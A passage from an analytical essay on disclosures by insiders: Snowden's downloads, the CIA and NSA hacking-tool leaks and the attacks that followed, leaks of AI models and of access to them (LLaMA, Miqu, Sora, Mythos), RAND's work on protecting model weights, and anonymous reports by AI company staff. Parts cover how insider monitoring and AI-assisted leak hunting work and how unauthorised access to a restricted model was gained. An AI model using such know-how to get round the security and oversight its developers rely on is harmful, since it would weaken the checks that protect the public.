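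His most important criticism concerned the figure of 1.5 million documents. Michael Flynn, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said of Snowden that "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, a former NSA director, said the agency could count only what Snowden had touched and might have downloaded. If so, the total is closer to an upper limit than a count, and the share unrelated to privacy is also uncertain.

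Gellman also found mistakes about Snowden's life. The committee said Snowden had lied about earning the equivalent of a high school diploma, but Gellman had seen the official Maryland record, which showed that he passed the test in 2004 with a score of 3550, when he needed 2250. The committee replied in a footnote to its full report, released with heavy redactions that December, that Snowden had written online in 2006 that he had no diploma, which is weaker evidence than an official test record.

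This mistake is a reason to be cautious about the parts of the report that nobody outside government can check, including its examples of damage, though it has no bearing on what Snowden copied. The House Intelligence Committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, because it did not want to interfere with a possible prosecution. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues.

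The evidence that Russia obtained the files is weak, at least in the unredacted text. The committee did not explain how the Russian politician would have known what Snowden shared. Snowden told the New York Times in October 2013 that he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and taken none to Russia. The Century Foundation adds that he was trying to reach Ecuador when the United States revoked his passport, stranding him in Moscow. The Defense Department's 13 issues also measure the greatest possible damage, because the department assessed every document Snowden might have removed, not only those an enemy was known to have.

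Gellman asked what should count as damage. He and a colleague had reported that the NSA was breaking into the private networks of large internet companies. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others then encrypted the links between their data centres, so the NSA probably lost that access, or at least found it harder to get. An intelligence officer could call this damage, while a customer of these companies could call it a successful reform. Revealing how a surveillance programme works can end it, because the people under surveillance can protect themselves, whereas revealing how an atomic bomb works helps other people build one and leaves the owner's intact.

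The committee's argument about official channels is weaker than it looks, at least for the telephone records. The government was already reporting on that programme to the intelligence committees of both houses, so Snowden would have been complaining to people who knew about it and had let it continue. He might have found allies, since three senators later supported the American Civil Liberties Union in court. But members of Congress could not openly discuss a secret programme, and he had good reason to doubt that a private complaint would end it.

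### Selection at the moment of copying

Snowden's defenders and critics disagree about how many documents he took. The exact number matters less than it might seem, because Greenwald and the committee agree that Snowden took a great deal of sensitive material he did not intend to publish. Greenwald had no reason to invent his claim about thousands of blueprints, since it made his source look reckless.

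The Verizon order was enough to make the government acknowledge the telephone records programme and to get the case into court, so Greenwald's claim that Snowden needed the blueprints as proof is not true of that programme. The order is close to an ideal example of minimum proof because it showed which company had to hand over which records and how often, but nobody could have used it to build a surveillance system.

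The argument is stronger for some of the other stories. The public could not have judged the NSA's intrusion into the internet companies' networks without learning something about how it worked, because people objected to the method itself. An insider also cannot always tell in advance which document will be decisive. Ellsberg needed thousands of pages to show a pattern of deception, and Snowden was describing many programmes at once. These are good reasons to take more than one document, but they do not justify taking whatever a script can download.

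Snowden also had time to choose what to take, since about ten months passed between the start of his mass downloads and his flight to Hong Kong. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he first saved the files to his own drive on the NSA's network and only later moved them to portable storage. He could have sorted them in between and left the blueprints behind. Sorting would have required him to spend more time handling the files at work and made him more likely to get caught. Copying everything may therefore have been safer for him, but it moved the risk to other people.

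Snowden could not have read and sorted 1.5 million documents. Reading one a minute for eight hours a day, five days a week, would take about twelve years. The committee thought Snowden himself probably did not know everything he had removed. Someone who has not read a document cannot know whether it reveals wrongdoing or explains how to build something, so they cannot have decided on principle to take it.

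The journalists could correct this only in part. By the committee's count, news organisations had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 of the documents by August 2016, less than a tenth of one percent. That impressive restraint supports Snowden's decision to use intermediaries. But each journalist who received an archive also had to protect it from foreign governments. If Snowden had taken only the Verizon order and a few hundred documents he had read, the lawsuit and the USA Freedom Act could still have followed, and nobody would have had to guard blueprints.

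## Hacking tools leaked from the CIA and the NSA

Snowden did not want anyone to publish the NSA's blueprints. In 2016 and 2017, two other releases exposed tools that American agencies use to break into computers. WikiLeaks published CIA documents in a series called Vault 7 but at first held back the working code. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools that anyone could download and run. Four weeks later, attackers used one of them to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

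### What a hacking tool is

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider do things that the computer's owner never allowed. A hacking tool uses such a flaw to get into a computer, where it may copy files, switch on a microphone or spread to other machines. The software's maker cannot repair a flaw it does not know about, so a spy agency that discovers one has a reason to keep it secret.

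Like model weights, these tools need only a computer to run, and nobody can recall them once they leak. But the maker of the software a tool attacks can release a patch, and the tool then stops working on every machine with the patch installed. Publishing a tool therefore gives it to new users but also makes it less useful to the agency that built it.

### Vault 7

WikiLeaks began its Vault 7 series on 7 March 2017 with 8,761 documents and files from the CIA's hacking division. The files described tools for breaking into iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers, and for turning Samsung televisions into microphones. WikiLeaks said in its announcement, *Vault 7* (2017), that its source wanted a public debate about whether the CIA's hacking exceeded its legal powers and who was overseeing it. WikiLeaks also said it would not distribute "'armed' cyberweapons" until people agreed on how to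 analyse, disarm and publish them.

WikiLeaks mostly kept to this. By October it had published user guides and a limited amount of source code (the instructions that programmers write) for 35 tools, according to the CIA's internal investigation, *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017). On 9 November it released the source code of Hive, a system for controlling the agency's hacking software. WikiLeaks' *Vault 8* (2017) said the code contained no unrepaired flaws that others could exploit. A journalist quoted in Help Net Security's *Vault 8* thought criminals could reuse parts of the code but already had plenty of other examples to copy.

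People disagree about how much harm Vault 7 did. The government says the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff at risk, and a former CIA official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor". But Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) describes the leak as largely inconsequential, since most of the material was instruction manuals for old tools.

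Both could be right, because they measure different things. A manual can help a target recognise a tool, but it does not let a stranger run one. Once targets can recognise a tool, the CIA has to replace it and abandon operations that depend on it. Vault 7 seems to have harmed the CIA a good deal while giving other hackers fairly little.

WikiLeaks received much more than it published. The CIA investigators thought it had everything from two of the division's systems, one of which stored source code. They had only moderate confidence that WikiLeaks lacked the folder of finished tools.

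### Joshua Schulte

The source was Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build the tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the prosecution's account. In March 2016, after Schulte quarrelled with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch. He then restored his own administrator access to a project he had left. Managers caught him, warned him and took away his privileges.

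But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to copy the division's entire archive of tools and delete hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

Prosecutors said Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA. The judge also thought he had acted out of anger and spite rather than altruism, according to Fortune (2024). The timing supports this, since he took the files within weeks of the dispute. Timing alone is not conclusive, because Snowden also began his mass downloads soon after a reprimand, but there is much less evidence of principle in Schulte's case.

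The main evidence that Schulte acted on principle is what WikiLeaks said about its source. WikiLeaks also said the archive had been circulating among former government hackers and contractors, which does not fit the evidence that Schulte copied it himself. WikiLeaks may have been trying to protect him, but its account of his motive deserves some caution too.

Schulte never defended the leak in court as a public service. He told jurors that the CIA and FBI had made him a scapegoat (Neumeister and Hays, 2022). He could hardly deny being the source and also explain his motive, so his silence about it proves little. In jail he planned what he called an "information war" against the government, and wrote in a journal that he would close embassies and break up diplomatic relationships. These aims are somewhat political, but they have little to do with overseeing the CIA.

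In March 2020, the first jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to investigators but could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in July 2022, and a third convicted him of offences involving child sexual abuse images in 2023. On 1 February 2024, the judge sentenced him to 40 years. According to Courthouse News, all but 80 months of the sentence was for the leak and related crimes.

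Schulte's sentence was the longest in America for an unauthorised disclosure of defence secrets outside traditional spying, according to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, an analysis by the press-freedom group RCFP. Prosecutors had asked for life in prison. Prosecutors usually argue that leaking to the public is no better than spying, but here they contrasted Schulte with people who give the media small amounts of information out of a "misguided sense of the public interest". They compared him to Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, American officials who spied for Moscow, citing his intent to harm the country, how much he took and the consequences of the leak.

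### The Shadow Brokers

According to Packt's *Pandora's box busts open*, the Shadow Brokers announced on 13 August 2016 that they had tools from the Equation Group, a hacking team linked to the NSA. They tried to auction the material and later offered tools to individual buyers. In April 2017 they released a large cache for anyone to use, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software.

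The tools spread quickly. According to the security company mnemonic (2017), more than 200,000 machines reportedly had DoublePulsar by 25 April. This program from the release gives an intruder continuing access. Users could also adapt the tools. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* (De Tomas Colatin) notes that someone modified a tool for attacking Cisco equipment so that it worked on newer versions of the software.

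Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or whether an insider helped them. An analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *ShadowBrokers Obtained Stolen NSA Info Via Rogue Insider* thought an insider was responsible, because the files seemed to come from an internal system or code store. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, considered a state more likely and Russia the obvious candidate, since few countries could both hack the NSA and risk publishing the results.

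Fifteen months into their investigation, officials still did not know whether the NSA leak came from a hack, an insider or both, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. An insider could have taken the files without intending anyone to publish them.

The group tried to sell the tools, which suggests that starting a debate was not its main aim, though a government could have staged the auction as a disguise. Either way, the case is poor evidence of what a principled insider would choose, but much better evidence of what can happen after someone publishes a working tool.

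### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The White House later put the count at more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, according to MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017). Tom Bossert, the president's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea and said the attack had cost billions of dollars.

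The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. The attack could have been much worse, but a security researcher found a way to switch WannaCry off that evening.

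NotPetya followed on 27 June. Six Russian military intelligence officers and their colleagues hid it in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020). It spread from Ukrainian networks to companies abroad. NotPetya also demanded a ransom, but this was a pretence, because the attackers could not restore the files even if a victim paid.

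The NotPetya attack cost FedEx about $400 million and an American drug company more than $500 million. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House put the total in the billions, and estimates reported in CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* go as high as $10 billion.

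The Shadow Brokers' release did not cause all of this damage. NotPetya used EternalBlue and a related tool only if two other methods failed. At Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital system that lost some critical computers for about a week, the malware spread by stealing users' login details. Russia would probably have done serious damage even without the leaked tools. WannaCry depended much more directly on the leak, though North Korea might eventually have found another way to spread it.

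Even with that allowance, the NSA leak differs sharply from the case of the atomic spies. The Soviet Union needed about four years to turn what Fuchs and Hall gave it into a successful test, and it never used the bomb in war. The first major attack with the NSA's tools came four weeks after their release, and its victims had no part in the agency's decisions.

### Whether publication led to repairs

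Supporters of such leaks say the leaks make everyone safer in the end. If the CIA or NSA can use a flaw in a phone, a foreign government or a criminal may find it too, so keeping it secret leaves the agency's own citizens exposed. According to AlterNet, WikiLeaks accused the CIA of ignoring the government's process for deciding which flaws to report to software makers. Publishing the flaws forces companies to repair them and makes it harder for officials to avoid a debate about stockpiling them.

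This is a serious argument about government policy, but publication deserves little credit for fixing the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft patched current versions of Windows in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool. The group's earlier announcement may have prompted someone to warn Microsoft, in which case the threat of a leak did some good, but the company did not need a public copy of the tool to fix the flaw.

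The patch protected only the computers that had it installed. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected could have been patched but were not. About 5 percent of the service's computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer routinely patched.

Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack. By the evening of 14 May, 44 percent of GP practices in England had installed the patches they needed. Publication may therefore have sped up some patching, but mainly by leading to an attack whose damage the patches could have prevented. eWeek's *Wikileakes Publishes Purported CIA Document Trove on Cyber Operations* had warned in March that leaking attack code and unknown flaws would probably make matters worse.

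An insider who wants a software flaw fixed can report it privately to the software's maker. The maker reproduces the problem, writes a fix and sends it to users, and the technical details can stay secret until most users have installed it. For a government employee, this would still be an unauthorised disclosure and probably a crime. But the information would go to the company best able to make the hacking tool useless rather than to everyone who might want to use it.

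A company may be slow to fix a flaw reported to it privately, and once it does, skilled attackers can sometimes work out the flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version. Private reporting also leaves the public unaware that the agency was keeping flaws secret, so someone who objects to stockpiling as a policy would need to make a second disclosure about the agency's conduct.

### Whether the debate needed the tools

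People debating stockpiling need facts such as how many flaws an agency holds, how long it has kept them and who decides whether to report them. An internal policy document or a record of one decision could supply much of this. Even naming the affected products could show attackers where to look, so an insider would do better to withhold the names until the flaws are fixed.

Working code is more convincing than a document, but a few experts could test it in private, as they did with Vanunu's evidence. Vault 7 provided much of that proof without publishing a usable set of hacking tools, because its manuals showed what the CIA could do. It still exposed far more of the CIA's methods than a debate about the agency's legal powers required.

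The Shadow Brokers' release gave critics of stockpiling strong evidence. After WannaCry, it was clear that an agency could lose its tools and that strangers could use them against hospitals. But a person who releases a dangerous tool to prove that it is dangerous causes the harm they are warning about.

Vault 7 also exposed poor security at the CIA. The agency's investigators found that employees shared administrator passwords and that nobody monitored what users did on the network. The CIA did not notice the theft for almost a year, and might never have noticed if Schulte had given the files to a foreign government that kept quiet. An employee could have reported the shared passwords and lack of monitoring to the congressional intelligence committees in a few sentences, without copying any of the tools.

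## AI models leaked by people with authorised access

There is no public record of anyone leaking a leading AI company's most advanced weights on principle. The known leaks are smaller. In 2023 and 2024, two language models that their developers had shared with selected outsiders ended up online, and a group of artists let the public use a video model without giving anyone a copy. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took AI secrets because he wanted to build a business.

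### LLaMA

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA in February 2023. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI kept their newest models on their own servers, but Meta let approved researchers download the weights. It considered applications case by case, and its licence prohibited commercial use.

About a week after applications opened, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file by torrent also pass it on to others, so there was no single server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

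The leaker used the name "llamanon", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), but little else is known about them. They may not have had authorised access, since an approved researcher could have passed them the files. The only hint of a motive is a post on Meta's code page suggesting that the company could save bandwidth by using the torrent. The post seems to mock the application process, but someone else may have written it.

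The people who welcomed the leak gave clearer reasons. Di Ferrante told The Verge that open systems stop OpenAI and a few others from gaining a monopoly on complex models. Theodore Hall had made a similar argument about the American bomb. But the leaker may not have shared this view. LLaMA was also an odd target for anyone who did, because Meta was already giving the weights to outside researchers.

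Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a copy, saying that publishing the model infringed its copyright. That copy went offline, but the model had already spread by torrent.

The leaked files were not a finished chatbot, and running them took some technical skill. Most people did not own the hardware to run the largest of the four models, but the second smallest could run on one data-centre chip, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Meta said this model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests.

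People quickly built on LLaMA. In mid-March, less than two weeks after the leak, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a chatbot based on the smallest version, but soon took it down because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca shows how quickly a skilled team could adapt LLaMA, but it doesn't show the leak's effect, because Stanford could have obtained the weights from Meta. Other users had LLaMA write dating profiles and hold conversations on Tinder.

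In a letter dated 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, what he had done to prevent the leak of LLaMA. They accepted that open models can help researchers find and fix problems, but said Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They asked whether the company had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. They also noted that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be from someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

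VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. The leak may have made that decision easier, since Meta had already lost control over who had the first version. But Meta's chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success, so Meta might well have released Llama 2 the same way without the leak.

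It is also hard to say how much harm the leak did. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, replied to warnings of this kind that nobody seemed to have documented any malicious use of language models. Both views date from around the time of the leak, before anyone had much time to misuse the model or detect its misuse.

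Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would probably reduce trust between companies and academics and make it "harder for people to release things". If she was right, the leaker harmed researchers who had followed Meta's terms and might want access to the next model.

### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that in early tests by enthusiasts, the model matched or beat the best open model from the French company Mistral, and that on one test, only OpenAI's GPT-4 did better.

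Some people suspected Mistral of leaking its own model for publicity. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, then said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released it. He called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The company had made it by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published six months earlier.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had rounded its weights so it would run on weaker computers. Another user soon posted an unquantised version. Mensch also said the copy was watermarked, which may be how Mistral traced it to a customer. A watermark can help a company find a leaker, which may deter others, but it does not help get the model back.

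Mistral's response was mild. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and he left a joking comment on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built its reputation on publishing weights, the model was out of date, and the leak let him advertise that better ones were coming. A company whose best closed model leaked would not have these reasons to be relaxed.

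Mensch's phrase is also the only public account of the employee's motive, and it suggests excitement about a good model more than a grievance. The leak revealed no wrongdoing at Mistral.

### Sora and access without weights

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists OpenAI had invited to test Sora, its unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it. They put up a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a description and get a video of up to ten seconds. The artists had a grievance, and they posted the page with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords".

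In the letter, the protesting artists said that hundreds of artists were testing and promoting Sora without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that OpenAI required its approval before they could share any video. They were not against AI art, but hoped OpenAI would become "more open, more artist friendly", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024), which counted more than 600 signatures. OpenAI answered that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback.

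The artists never had Sora's weights. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) explains that the developer Tibor Blaho examined the code of the artists' page and found that it sent each request to OpenAI's servers using stored login details. OpenAI could therefore stop the page from working by cutting off access. It did so the same day, and after that nobody outside the company could make another video.

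Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, noted that losing the code and weights would have been far more damaging. OpenAI could revoke the access that the artists shared, but Meta could not take back the model that llamanon leaked. Sharing access also leaves the developer's safeguards in place. It is therefore a much less dangerous form of protest than leaking the model itself, provided the developer finds out.

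The artists could have made their case without opening the tool. Sora was already public knowledge, because OpenAI had been showing videos from it since February, and OpenAI did not deny that the programme existed, only that it was unfair. The artists' letter described the company's conduct. Opening the tool was effective mainly at attracting attention, and it led OpenAI to suspend access for all testers, including those who had not taken part.

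Developers don't always find out so quickly. In April 2026, a few people in a private online chat group began using Anthropic's model Mythos on the day it was announced. Anthropic had given the model to only about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group combined that person's access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

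Nobody in the Mythos group is reported to have given a principled reason, and they apparently did not use the model for attacks. They had access to Mythos but not its weights, so Anthropic could in theory revoke their access, as OpenAI had revoked the public's. Unlike the artists, who announced what they were doing, the Mythos group kept quiet.

Mythos had also leaked in a milder way. Before the announcement, Anthropic accidentally left details about the model in a public database, and Fortune reported that it existed. No insider had chosen to disclose it. The public learned about an unreleased model, but nobody gained the ability to run it.

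### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but did not include a model's weights.

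His motive seems to have been commercial. In June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Nothing suggests he thought Google was doing wrong or believed the public should have the documents.

It is less clear that Ding transferred any of the documents. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Even if he had transferred them, a recipient would have needed to manufacture chips and build a data centre to use them. In that respect the documents were more like Klaus Fuchs's bomb design than like LLaMA, which needed only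 a suitable computer to run.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

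Ding's case shows that an engineer at a leading company could copy valuable technical files for about a year. It is almost no help in predicting what a principled insider would take, because someone starting a rival company needs the technology and has no use for evidence of wrongdoing.

### What security researchers say about insiders

RAND, the research organisation where Daniel Ellsberg had access to the Pentagon Papers, has studied how AI companies could protect their model weights. RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It reported that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked irretrievably, citing LLaMA and Miqu.

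The researchers focused on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of making a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

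Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Many employees need to use a model, but few need to read its weights, so a company can have everyone else query the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. The size of the files helps too. At two bytes per weight, the biggest LLaMA model would take up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, but the published files of Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, are twelve times that size. A company is more likely to notice a transfer that large, but only if it monitors for one.

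Know-how is harder to contain, because an engineer can leave with a technique in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies could protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

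The researchers listed 44 ways an attacker could obtain these techniques. The experts they consulted thought it highly feasible for even the least capable attackers to exploit risks involving staff, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference. The researchers also described five levels of security. Formal programmes for detecting insider threats start at the third, which the researchers think leading companies could probably begin working towards now. The top two involve measures such as isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel by the companies' researchers, and some companies might need government help to reach them.

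These defences do much more to prevent capability disclosures than conduct disclosures. An employee who can only use a model through an interface cannot leak its weights, but can still tell a reporter that the model exists or that managers ignored a warning. But a company that watches for unusual downloads may also catch someone collecting documents to prove such a claim. As security improves, a principled insider may have fewer records and have to rely more on testimony, which outsiders will find harder to believe.

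### Why the early cases may not predict a frontier leak

LLaMA and Miqu leaked from groups of outsiders who already had copies. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers it barely knew, and Mistral had given its model to customers. An employee of a company that keeps its best weights on its own servers would first have to copy them off those servers, which takes more planning than forwarding a file. These leaks are therefore better evidence about the risks of sharing weights with many people than about what a company's own staff will do.

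The leakers could also tell themselves that they were doing little harm, because both companies favoured open models and had already shared the weights with others. An employee who leaked a closed frontier model would be defying a decision not to share it with anyone, and would know that it might be dangerous. That should put off many people who would happily have shared LLaMA. But a closed model might attract a leaker who strongly objects to one company having so much power, which was less of a concern with LLaMA.

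The consequences would probably be worse too, so the lack of a disaster after the LLaMA leak offers little reassurance. LLaMA's text was often unreliable. By April 2026, Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and an early version had helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Someone with the weights of such a model could look for flaws in other people's software without a company monitoring them.

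The number of people with access also matters. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the companies using Mythos probably had access to it, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also inferred that China must already have breached it, which is a guess. His argument applies more to using the model than to copying its weights, which far fewer people can reach. But each company that receives a model gives access to employees whom the developer did not choose.

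No insider is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model's weights on principle. Those who objected to their employer's secrecy may have thought a leak too dangerous, or they may never have had permission to copy the files. The public record does not show which explanation is right, so it is only weak evidence that principled insiders prefer to expose their employer's conduct rather than leak its models.

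The record may also be incomplete. People would soon notice a frontier model posted online, but an insider who gave one to a foreign government would have strong reason to hide the transfer, and so would the government. The public did not learn what Hall had done until about fifty years later. A company that discovered such a theft might also keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers and investors.

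## What AI company staff have told the public since 2024

Staff at AI companies have disclosed a good deal about their employers since 2024, mostly what the companies were doing and what they knew about the dangers. A few gave their names, but most spoke anonymously to journalists.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about their freedom to discuss the risks of AI. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six withheld their names, according to TIME. In the letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) complained that AI companies knew much that outsiders did not, such as what their systems could do and how well the safety measures worked, and that the companies had only weak duties to share this with governments and none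 to share it with civil society.

The signatories thought employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the company. Whistleblower laws offered little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to accept four principles. The first would bar companies from using contracts to ban criticism about risks, and from punishing critics by interfering with financial benefits they had already earned. The second would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The third would let staff raise concerns with the public too, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". The fourth would protect people who publish confidential information about risks after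 other processes have failed.

Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable trade secrets, so an employee who published them could hardly claim to follow these principles. The protection for publishing confidential information does not mention trade secrets, but the signatories accepted that staff "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". They also accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to remain free to go public until then.

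These limits resemble the Tshwane Principles' condition that a person disclose no more than is reasonably necessary. The signatories did not say who should decide what is necessary, and an employee might argue that only the weights could prove how dangerous a model is. But the signatories wanted the public to know about capabilities, safeguards and levels of risk, which staff can usually describe in words or show with test results.

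The signatories needed the companies' agreement, so they had a tactical reason to respect trade secrets, whatever they privately believed. What one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, was willing to lose is a better guide to how strongly they felt. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns, says this put about $2 million of his shares at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. VentureBeat reported that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly and wanted to be free to say so. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements.

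OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic was preparing to publish one in December 2025. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. It adds that executives fear giving staff a licence to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. The disclosures staff have made give little support to that fear.

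### Sixteen anonymous cases

AIWI tracked 30 cases of anonymous disclosure by insiders between March 2025 and February 2026. It counts 16 as related to AI safety, which it defines broadly. Of those 16, AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven about OpenAI, six about Elon Musk's company xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. All 16 are disclosures about conduct, though the conduct varies widely.

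| Subject | Cases |
|---|---|
| Safety of products (5) | Meta's chatbot rules on children; OpenAI's shortened safety tests; xAI's handling of child sexual abuse material; xAI's decision to let its Grok chatbot produce pornography; changes to Grok's instructions that led to extremist answers |
| Honesty and treatment of critics (4) | OpenAI's search for leakers; its subpoenas to non-profit critics; its reluctance to publish research on job losses; alleged lies by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to its board |
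| Work for governments (3) | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses; xAI's Pentagon contract; use of Grok to monitor US federal workers |
| Staff and teams (2) | OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team; the departure of half of xAI's founders |
| Troubled projects (2) | Delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres; the failure of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth model in internal tests |

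The case about Grok's instructions came closest to a disclosure of technology, because xAI employees disclosed an analysis of internal code. The analysis helped explain why the chatbot had misbehaved, but nobody could have used it to run Grok without the weights. Engineers also told reporters that Behemoth, an unreleased model, was not ready, and they did not need to hand over the model to explain this.

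One source revealed that OpenAI's security team looked for leakers by giving a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, email and documents, then feeding it news articles to identify who had seen the leaked information. Knowing this might help other leakers avoid detection, much as Snowden's disclosures helped people avoid surveillance. Knowing it also gives sources a selfish reason to disclose less, because a long passage from an internal document is easier to trace than a general description.

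AIWI's total overstates how much AI company staff have disclosed. The sources in the three government cases included Pentagon officials and federal workers, and the story about Altman drew on more than 250 interviews, some with people who gave their names. AIWI also relied on public reporting and did not ask the companies to confirm it.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on a 200-page internal Meta document that set rules for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and to give false medical information if they added a disclaimer. Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the rules. The source was an anonymous employee.

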